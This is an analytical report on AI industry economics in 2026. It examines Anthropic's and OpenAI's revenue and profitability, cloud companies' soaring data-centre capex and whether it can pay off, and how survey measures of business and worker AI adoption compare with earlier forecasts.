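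By Sacra's figures, customers spending over $100,000 a year supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230 each. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of these large customers rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months.

OpenAI has more individual users, but its recent growth also came mainly from businesses. Its business revenue doubled in the third quarter, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Blake reports that business revenue also passed half of the company's total, which OpenAI had not expected until the end of the year. These figures imply that business sales rose by about $2.5 billion in three months and all other sales by less than $1 billion.

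Better models probably helped too. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and infers that new models are important to growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share also includes existing work that customers move to the newest model.

### Are customers paying what AI costs?

A company can sell almost any amount if it charges less than its product costs to provide. TechnoEdge reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. It spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in, so its sales don't show how much customers would buy at prices that covered all its spending.

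Anthropic's finances are healthier than its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 suggests. Tully explains that most of the loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became a bigger liability as the company's value rose, but Anthropic paid no cash. Excluding that charge, share-based pay and a few other items, Anthropic made a profit of $1.62 billion, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash.

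*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic profitable, which is too generous because share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) notes that the company made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. That is still a small loss for a company growing so fast. In 2025, it lost more than $8 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion.

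Anthropic's sales now cover its computing costs. For each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, it took in less than 70 cents at the end of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third, when it rented $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. That spending includes training future models, so customers are paying more than the cost of the computing needed to serve them.

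It is unclear how much revenue is left after the direct cost of serving customers. In June, analysts at PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44%. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a cost that would leave about 85%. But Kahn's figure for research computing alone, $9.7 billion in six months, is larger than the roughly $8.9 billion that Sacra's figures imply for all computing in those months, so the 85% may be unreliable.

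### Who the customers are

Another doubt is that AI companies are selling to each other. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer models from Anthropic's rivals. 程 adds that some of the same companies are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and competitors. If a start-up pays for Claude with investors' money, that revenue may depend more on the investors' hopes than on anyone's use of the product, and it could disappear when the funding ends.

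Anthropic now depends less on a few buyers. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter. These figures don't show how many of the smaller customers also rely on investors' money.

Even after severe deductions, revenue would exceed the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast. Suppose we exclude everything Anthropic's five largest customers spend and the 5–7% of revenue that it estimates comes from customers who break its rules. If we then take off another 10%, the top of the estimated range for what Anthropic would lose under OpenAI's accounting method, its revenue falls from $81 billion to about $52 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion still brings the total above $100 billion. OpenAI would also have to lose about a quarter of its revenue for the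 total to match the forecast.

### Will they keep paying?

Kahn notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or stop with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about two months of sales at October's pace. But Anthropic's own spending commitments stretch over many years. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost.

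Companies often try new software on a small budget and then drop it, but they rarely increase a trial budget ninefold. The 900% retention figure therefore suggests that many customers have moved past the trial stage, though it can't show that they will stay. Almost nine tenths of Anthropic's current annualised revenue was added after the end of 2025, so most of this spending has not yet been through a second annual budget.

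Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames models that had fallen behind rivals in practical use, concerns about one model's data retention, and possibly a seasonal dip. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the same quarter after a slower period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. Because customers can switch, one company's sales may be much less secure than the combined total that most forecasters tried to predict.

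### What they pay and what they gain

Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much more or much less than what they gain. If a $12 coding job saves a programmer a day, the programmer's employer gets nearly all of the benefit, and Anthropic's revenue rises by only $12. Price cuts can lower revenue while increasing the benefit to customers. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers gained that money to the extent that they would have bought the same work at the old prices.

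Revenue can also overstate the benefit. Anthropic charges for tokens whether or not the agent finishes the job, and managers may buy AI because their competitors have it, before they know whether it helps.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that AI developers' revenue already makes up a noticeable share of the software industry's output. It also reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. These findings are compatible because a few thousand firms can spend enough to multiply a developer's sales while the typical firm changes very little. For example, fewer than 12,000 customers supply about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue.

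## Why did data-centre spending outrun forecasts, and can it pay?

OpenAI and Anthropic run their models largely on computers that other companies own. Five of those companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, spent $155 billion on capex in 2022 and planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Analysts' forecasts were too low for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the shortfall grew each year.

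| Year | Capex of the five companies | Growth | Growth analysts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | | |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | About 20% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | About 20% |
| 2026 | $755 billion (forecast) | 98% | About 24% |

*Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the average Wall Street forecast was for capital spending to grow 20% that year. That would have taken spending to about $180 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025. Actual spending was about 1.3 times the forecast in 2024 and 1.4 times in 2025.

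The 24% for 2026 comes from the market research firm TrendForce and covers a slightly different group of companies. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) predicted that eight cloud companies would spend more than $520 billion, up from about $420 billion. TrendForce then raised the forecast at least six times in a year, first to more than $600 billion in November (*CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026*, 2025) and then to more than $710 billion in February (*Top Eight CSPs’ CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026*, 2026).

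| Date of TrendForce's forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | Over $520 billion | About 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | Over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | Over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | About $830 billion | 79% |
| Early August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | About 90% |
| Late August 2026 | 9 | About $920 billion | 98% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

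The ninth company is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. TrendForce's growth rates imply that ByteDance spent about $23 billion in 2025. If its spending doubled in 2026, the original eight companies would account for about $910 billion of the latest forecast, or 1.75 times the first forecast.

The latest figure, $957 billion, may be a little high. In August TrendForce attributed nearly 90% of its forecast to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and that share of $957 billion is about $860 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the first four companies' own guidance and gets $720–740 billion, and Oracle's planned $65 billion brings the total to about $795 billion. If the companies' guidance is right, the ratio falls from 1.75 to about 1.6.

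Spending may also be levelling off for the moment. Fitzgerald reports that the four largest spenders' capex rose 22% in the third quarter to more than $210 billion, bringing the total since January to over $515 billion. Their guidance implies they will spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

### More machines or dearer machines?

Capex has risen much faster than the number of servers it buys. TrendForce expected capex to grow about 90% in 2026 but AI server shipments to grow only 31%, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Spending per server would then rise by about 45%. Some of that increase pays for more powerful servers, and some pays for higher prices on the same parts.

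Memory chips have had the steepest price rises. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, with a further increase of about 270%. Together, these increases make memory about six times as expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026. If they had bought all of it at six times the old price, the price increase would account for about 39% of their capex.

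The real share is probably smaller, because companies bought some memory earlier or under older contracts. In May, Microsoft was planning to spend $190 billion, and TrendForce (2026) attributed about $25 billion of that, or 13%, to higher component prices.

TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Its earlier forecast was about $1.3 trillion. The Chinese news site 金融界, in *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), gives TrendForce's main reasons for raising its growth forecast from 50% to 60%: complete servers cost more, shortages are pushing up quotes for parts, and some suppliers want payment in advance. The first two are price increases and the third moves spending to an earlier date, so none of them means that the companies ordered more machines.

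TrendForce's forecast that memory will reach 68% of capex in 2027 is hard to believe. If total capex in 2025 is 100, its August forecasts put the total at 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Without memory, those figures are 105 and 95, so spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall. Yet Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, expects its revenue to grow about 75% in the financial year that covers most of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia's products contain memory, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

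### Why the forecasts kept rising

Analysts rely heavily on what the companies say they will spend, and the companies also underestimated their own spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders' guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to about $730 billion in October. TrendForce first raised its forecast as the large American cloud companies published their results and new spending plans.

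The companies raised their spending plans because customers wanted more computing power than the companies had. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, attributes the faster growth in 2026 to AI agents that can work on long tasks. In *AI in 2026*, he had predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centres. There were some delays, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, but total spending still nearly doubled.

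Coding agents also helped push AI companies' revenue above forecasts, so the low forecasts of revenue and of capex are partly the same mistake.

### How much must customers spend?

Cahn is best known for estimating how much revenue the new data centres need. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, which he wrote in June 2024, starts from Nvidia's expected annualised sales, then about $150 billion. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips are only half the cost of a data centre, with energy, buildings and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubled it again, so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin:

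$$150 \times 2 \times 2 = 600$$

After allowing generously for the AI revenue that large technology companies might earn, Cahn concluded that about $500 billion was missing.

The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's equipment must produce over its life, not a target for annual sales, as Cahn says in his 2026 update, *AI's $1.5T Question*. If chips last four years, the equipment bought in one year needs $150 billion of revenue a year. The annual requirement reaches $600 billion only after companies have bought equipment at that rate for four years. Comparing $600 billion with OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time, $3.4 billion, made the gap look about four times too large.

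The same calculation now gives about $1.8 trillion, up from the $1.5 trillion Cahn got in July. Nvidia had data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 93% of its total. It expects total sales of $130 billion in the next quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the next quarter has an extra week. After adjusting for that week, and assuming data centres keep their 93% share, annualised data-centre sales are about $449 billion. Doubling that twice gives $1.8 trillion.

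Doubling the nine cloud companies' capex of $957 billion gives a similar figure, $1.9 trillion. Cahn expects the Nvidia method to become less reliable, because it leaves out the rising cost of memory and the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves.

Whether the spending pays off depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts and how large a margin its users need. The table shows the annual revenue needed to pay for about $900 billion of equipment, which is twice Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, with the cost spread evenly over the equipment's life.

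| Life of the equipment | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $430 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 4 years | $320 billion | $450 billion | $750 billion |
| 6 years | $215 billion | $300 billion | $500 billion |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest. The margin has to cover research, staff and profit, so an AI company that spends heavily on developing new models needs a larger one. Cahn argued in 2024 that chips would lose value faster than investors expected because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. A shortage helps old chips hold their value, since customers will rent them if they can't get new ones. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, which favours the lower rows of the table.

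To compare the requirement with actual sales, we need to count all the equipment now in use. If the five companies in the first table would have kept spending $150 billion a year without the AI boom, their extra spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $912 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors want a 15% return. On those assumptions, the equipment is now worth about $820 billion and must earn about 40% of that a year, or $330 billion, after electricity and other running costs.

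OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised sales of about $131 billion, and only part of that goes to data-centre owners. The owners also earn money from other cloud customers and from using AI in their own products, such as advertising. Some of the equipment bought in 2026 is not running yet. But unless those other sources already bring in a lot, the investment will pay off only if sales keep growing quickly.

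### What the investment assumes about productivity

Wachter and Wachter start from the spending and ask how productive AI must become to justify it. In their model, the best amount of equipment for a company rises in proportion to the productivity of its AI business, so a company that wants three times as much equipment must believe the business has become three times as productive.

They first estimate how much equipment the five companies had before the boom. In 2022 the companies spent $155 billion, which the model treats as just enough to replace the 25% that wore out. That implies a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to spend $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. If the companies increase their stock by a factor of *x* in the first year, then replace what wears out in each of the next three, they spend

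$$620 \times (1.75x - 0.75) = 2452, \quad \text{so } x \approx 2.7$$

Productivity in the AI business must rise about 2.7-fold for the spending to break even. In the model, that increase would add about 5 percentage points to the whole economy's output by 2030. The required increase doesn't depend much on the uncertain estimate for 2027 spending. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, it would still be about 2.4-fold. It varies more by company, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

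The method assumes that managers are investing sensibly, so it can't show that they are. Wachter and Wachter point out that the companies may be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competition could also lead to overbuilding even if AI is very valuable. If five companies each build enough to serve most of the market, some of their data centres will lack customers.

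Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that the companies risk bankruptcy if productivity doesn't rise enough. That risk varies greatly between them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large older businesses that could absorb losses, so their shareholders could lose a lot of money without any of the four companies going bankrupt.

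Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, projects that spending on data centres, power systems and chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That would average 3.63% of US output a year, a larger share than the railway, highway and telecoms booms took.

The projection requires little growth after 2027 if TrendForce's forecasts are right. TrendForce's figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 add up to about $2.9 trillion. That leaves $7.4 trillion for the following five years, or just under $1.5 trillion a year, which is about what TrendForce forecasts for 2027 alone. The comparison is rough because TrendForce includes Chinese companies and some spending unrelated to AI.

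The amount of computing the money would buy is much less certain. Data-centre capacity is usually measured by the electrical power a centre can draw. Wachter and Wachter use a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt but note that Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates reach $40 billion. $10.3 trillion would buy about 820 gigawatts at the lower cost and about 260 at the higher.

### Three different sceptical claims

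In June 2024, Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?*, one of the best-known debates about the spending. Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research, doubted that AI could solve problems valuable enough to justify about $1 trillion of investment over several years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected only a small effect on output within a decade. But Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to eventually automate about a quarter of work tasks, and the analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan thought it was too early to give up on profitable uses. Other contributors warned that shortages of chips and electricity might slow construction.

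Sceptics of AI investment have made at least three claims that need separate tests: that spending would soon stop, that revenue would not come, and that the investment would not earn back its cost.

The prediction that spending would soon stop has failed so far. Cahn wrote in 2024 that Nvidia's next chip would bring "a final surge in demand". Nvidia's annual sales were then $150 billion, and at its current rate it sells that much in less than four months. Covello was more careful about timing. He thought investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months, but warned that bubbles can last a long time and advised investors to keep their shares in companies supplying the equipment.

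Revenue has arrived, at least for the leading AI developers. Cahn accepts this and says coding agents have made it clearer how data centres could pay for themselves. He still thinks the industry needs another advance as big as coding agents to justify its spending, and estimates that the equipment bought since ChatGPT's launch must eventually bring in about $3 trillion.

Whether the investment will earn back its cost is still unknown, because a chip bought in 2026 that lasts four years will keep earning until 2030. The answer could also differ for society and for investors. Cahn compares data centres to railways, which were useful for generations although many of their investors lost their money. He thinks data-centre owners may do worse than railway owners, because a railway often has no competitor on its route, while anyone with enough money can buy chips and rent them out by the hour.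 He expects cheap computing to benefit the start-ups that use it.

Covello's doubt about returns is therefore still unresolved, even though the spending he questioned has grown so much. *The tension between AI and productivity*, in World Commerce Review, similarly argues that costs are rising too fast relative to productivity gains, and that investors may eventually stop paying. A long run of higher capex can't refute these arguments, because companies also spend heavily during bubbles.

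### Can the companies afford it?

For several years the large cloud companies could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but that is becoming harder. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a projection by the research firm Arete that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate in cash. The gap could be larger, because three years of spending at the 2026 rate would total about $2.2 trillion.

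Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, has already turned negative at some of these companies. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), a Chinese report on the October results of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, describes negative free cash flow alongside sold-out computing capacity and orders that run into 2028. According to its headline, Microsoft is issuing debt. A company with negative free cash flow needs savings or outside money to keep building, though it isn't necessarily losing money on AI.

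Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, thinks AI spending is vulnerable to large falls, but sees little evidence so far that the way companies finance it would make a fall much worse.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written summary of other reports. It puts Alphabet's commitments at over $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Signed contracts make a sudden halt to spending less likely, but they would make one more expensive if customers' demand fell short.

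Investors became much more nervous in November. AI stocks fell sharply for two days early in the month, then recovered some of their losses (AsiaOne, *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off*, 2026). On 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 14%, leaving its market value about $2.7 trillion below its October peak (Ma, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, 2026). Three days later the US stock market had its best day since April 2025, but it was still $5 trillion below its peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, 2026). AI stocks were falling again in early December (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

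These falls are weak evidence about whether data centres will pay. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, who returned on the day of the rebound, and US regulators were examining possible problems in its accounts. Ma cites Reuters' caution that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, also points to investors' doubts about whether the borrowed money will pay off. Share prices alone don't show how much of the falls came from those doubts and how much from Nvidia's own troubles.

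The companies' plans have changed much less than their share prices. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. By then, the four largest cloud companies had lowered the top of their combined spending guidance for 2026 by only $5 billion since July. Lower share prices could still slow construction by making it more expensive to raise money, and companies that can't pay for data centres from their own cash would be affected first.

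## Did businesses and workers take up AI as fast as expected?

The new data centres will pay for themselves only if more firms and workers use AI, or if existing users buy much more of it. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official record of how many US firms use AI. The bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since September 2023 it has asked them whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Their expectations are forecasts by the people who decide whether their firms use AI, and the survey results six months later show how accurate those forecasts were.

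*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper by Highfill and Samuels that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis released in July 2026, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. It finds that firms at first took up AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. TechInformed gives some of the figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

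The early miss was small in percentage points. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI in September 2023 at 3.7%. Growth of a quarter would have added about 0.9 points, and growth of 14% about 0.5. The direction of the miss is also a little uncertain, because Tabarrok puts the share at about 5% that winter, a rise of roughly a third. The two accounts may differ because they average the survey's results over different weeks.

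The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate, because the share of firms using AI rose by roughly 1.6 points every six months, from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025.

Firms underestimated how much their use of AI would grow in 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census results, puts actual use at 19.8% in early April and 24.6% in early October. Firms therefore expected a rise of about three percentage points at most, but use rose by nearly five.

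The form of the question may explain some of the shortfall. A firm that sees a 40% chance of using AI will probably not answer yes, but four in ten such firms will end up using it. The accuracy of firms' forecasts also varied greatly between industries. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and professional services, two of the heaviest users, underestimated how fast use would grow in their own sectors.

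### Why do adoption rates run from 18% to 88%?

Other surveys give much higher AI adoption rates than the Census Bureau's. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results with two others. In the Real-Time Population Survey, working-age adults answer questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, senior executives answer questions about their firms.

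| Survey | Date | What the question covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | Autumn 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | December 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with each firm counted in proportion to its staff | 32% |
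| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers using it daily in the last week | 12% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In manufacturing, the reported rate of AI use rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than two and a half times its old level. Joining the old and new figures in one chart therefore makes the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

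The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question still mentions the old name. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the change has made little visible difference so far.

AI adoption rates are higher when weighted by employment than when every firm counts equally, because large firms use AI more than small ones do. For example, if an economy had 99 firms of five workers each and one firm of 495, and only the large firm used AI, the adoption rate would be 1% of firms but 50% when weighted by employment. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. By October 2026, about 41% of these firms reported using AI, compared with 23% of firms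 with one to four employees.

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mostly because they sample different groups and count different things. Weighting by employment seems to explain less of the gap than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that such weighting raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78%, which is also weighted by employment.

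Some of the remaining gap comes from what people count as AI. When the Atlanta survey asks only about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, the rate falls from 78% to 54%. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may also ignore minor uses, since the bureau originally designed its question to capture significant ones. Executives may know more about what their firms do, but they may feel pressure to report using AI.

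The Census survey probably misses some use by staff. In that survey, 23% of firms report that workers use AI for work tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* estimates that these firms employ 41% of workers. But in another survey, 41% of workers say they use generative AI at work. The two surveys cover slightly different groups, but for both figures to be right, nearly everyone at those firms would have to use it. It is more likely that some managers don't know their staff use AI, although Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys. Only about 10% of businesses respond to the Census survey, which could bias its results in either direction.

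Of the 41% of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, most had used it in the previous week, but fewer than a third had used it daily. The highest published adoption rates count any use by an organisation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. A McKinsey survey cited by AI News put the figure at 88% of organisations. But the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which weighted its results to represent businesses of every size, found that only one in six used AI.

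Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the population survey for the share of workers who use it. He treats the executives' 78% as an upper limit on the share of workers who have access to AI at work. A forecast of "enterprise adoption" without a stated measure can look badly wrong by one of these figures and right by another.

### How much do people use it?

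The Real-Time Population Survey also measures the share of US work hours that people spend using generative AI. That share rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over roughly the same period, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives an average of about 5.8 hours per user in a 40-hour week in 2024, and 6.4 hours in 2026. About three quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from more people using AI, and a quarter from heavier use per person. New users may use AI less than earlier users, in which case the rise in the average understates how much earlier users have increased their use.

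The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that AI would assist 4% of work hours at the end of 2025. Todd puts the result at 5.7% (Todd calls it a share of work tasks, but the question was about hours). That is close to the panel's typical 75th percentile of 6%, so it was higher than most experts expected but not a great surprise.

The forecast missed because its baseline was too low. Murphy and colleagues had told panellists that AI assisted 2% of work hours in September 2024, a figure from an early version of the study. The study's economists later revised it to 4.1%, so the experts' median forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly below the level AI use had already reached in September 2024.

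$$\frac{5.7}{4} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{4.1}{2}}_{\text{wrong start: } 2.05} \times \underbrace{\frac{5.7/4.1}{4/2}}_{\text{slower growth: } 0.70} \;\approx\; 1.4$$

Panellists expected the share to double, but it grew by about 40%. Their forecast was still too low, only because the starting figure they saw was less than half the revised one.

The experts' longer-term forecasts look reasonable so far. Their median forecasts for the share of assisted hours were 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. That share has grown by about 28% a year since 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 9% in 2027 and 19% in 2030. The public's median of 10% for 2030 looks too low. Todd predicted 12% for 2027, which would require growth of more than 50% a year from now on. AI passed the same panel's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath more than four years early.

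Panellists who expected slow growth in AI use argued that organisations change their working methods slowly and that many jobs, such as plumbing and bartending, have little use for generative AI. Those who expected faster growth thought workers would get AI automatically through updates to their email, document and other software. If that happens, surveys may undercount AI use, because some people won't realise they are using it.

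Some panellists also pointed out that assisted hours could level off while AI's importance kept rising, because AI might finish a job quickly and free the worker to do something else. This may help explain why Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year while assisted hours per user rose so little. A programmer can give a coding agent a long job and work on something else while it runs, which raises the bill but barely adds to the hours the programmer spends with AI. Allen says heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to support AI investment.

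Most other measures of depth also show light use:

- **Executives' time.** More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly use AI, but their use averages only 1.5 hours a week.
- **Business functions.** The Census Bureau asked about 15 functions, including marketing, finance and human resources. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while production and distribution were among the least common.
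- **Spread among staff.** In a May 2026 survey of firms in seven central and southern states, 34% said a small share of their employees used AI regularly and 25% were still testing it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

Counting tasks makes AI look more widespread than counting hours does. Epoch AI surveyed workers about ten kinds of task. Among those who perform each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software, but AI rarely did most or all of the task. Someone who asks AI to check one paragraph of a long report counts as using it for writing, even if they spend another ten hours on the report without it. However, one worker in five said AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a colleague or contractor, which is a stronger sign of change than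 occasional help with a draft.

### Was breadth or depth harder to forecast?

Forecasts of depth were worse, mainly because data about the present were poor. LEAP's median for assisted hours at the end of 2025 was 1.7 points too low, slightly more than the entire rise from 2024 to that date. Firms' 2026 forecasts of whether they would use AI were also about two points too low, but the rate was almost 25%, and firms anticipated roughly half of the increase. The comparison slightly favours firms because they know their own plans, whereas LEAP's panellists had to estimate the behaviour of the whole workforce.

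AI companies, by contrast, have overestimated how much work AI would do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would do 90% of US coding within six months, which one LEAP panellist called "a fantastic dud". AI has since spread further in coding than in any other work, so the forecast may have been wrong mainly about the date. Forecasts of similarly rapid change across all office work will be much harder to meet, because AI assists with only about one work hour in sixteen.

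Consultancies' figures are often hard to compare with these surveys. Another LEAP panellist quoted a 2025 McKinsey report in which 92% of companies planned to increase their AI investment over the next three years, while only 1% of leaders called their company "mature" in its use of AI. The 92% figure refers to planned spending, which a company could increase by buying a few more subscriptions, regardless of how many employees will use them.

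*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) cites a more specific prediction, made by the research firm Gartner in March 2025, that AI agents will resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help by 2029. This forecast is about how much of the work AI handles, so a customer-service department could use AI every day and still fall far short of it. Checking the forecast will require defining a "common" issue and tracking how many customers get their problem solved without reaching a person. Neither the Census Bureau's adoption rate nor the share of assisted work hours measures this.

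## Did using AI make firms more productive?

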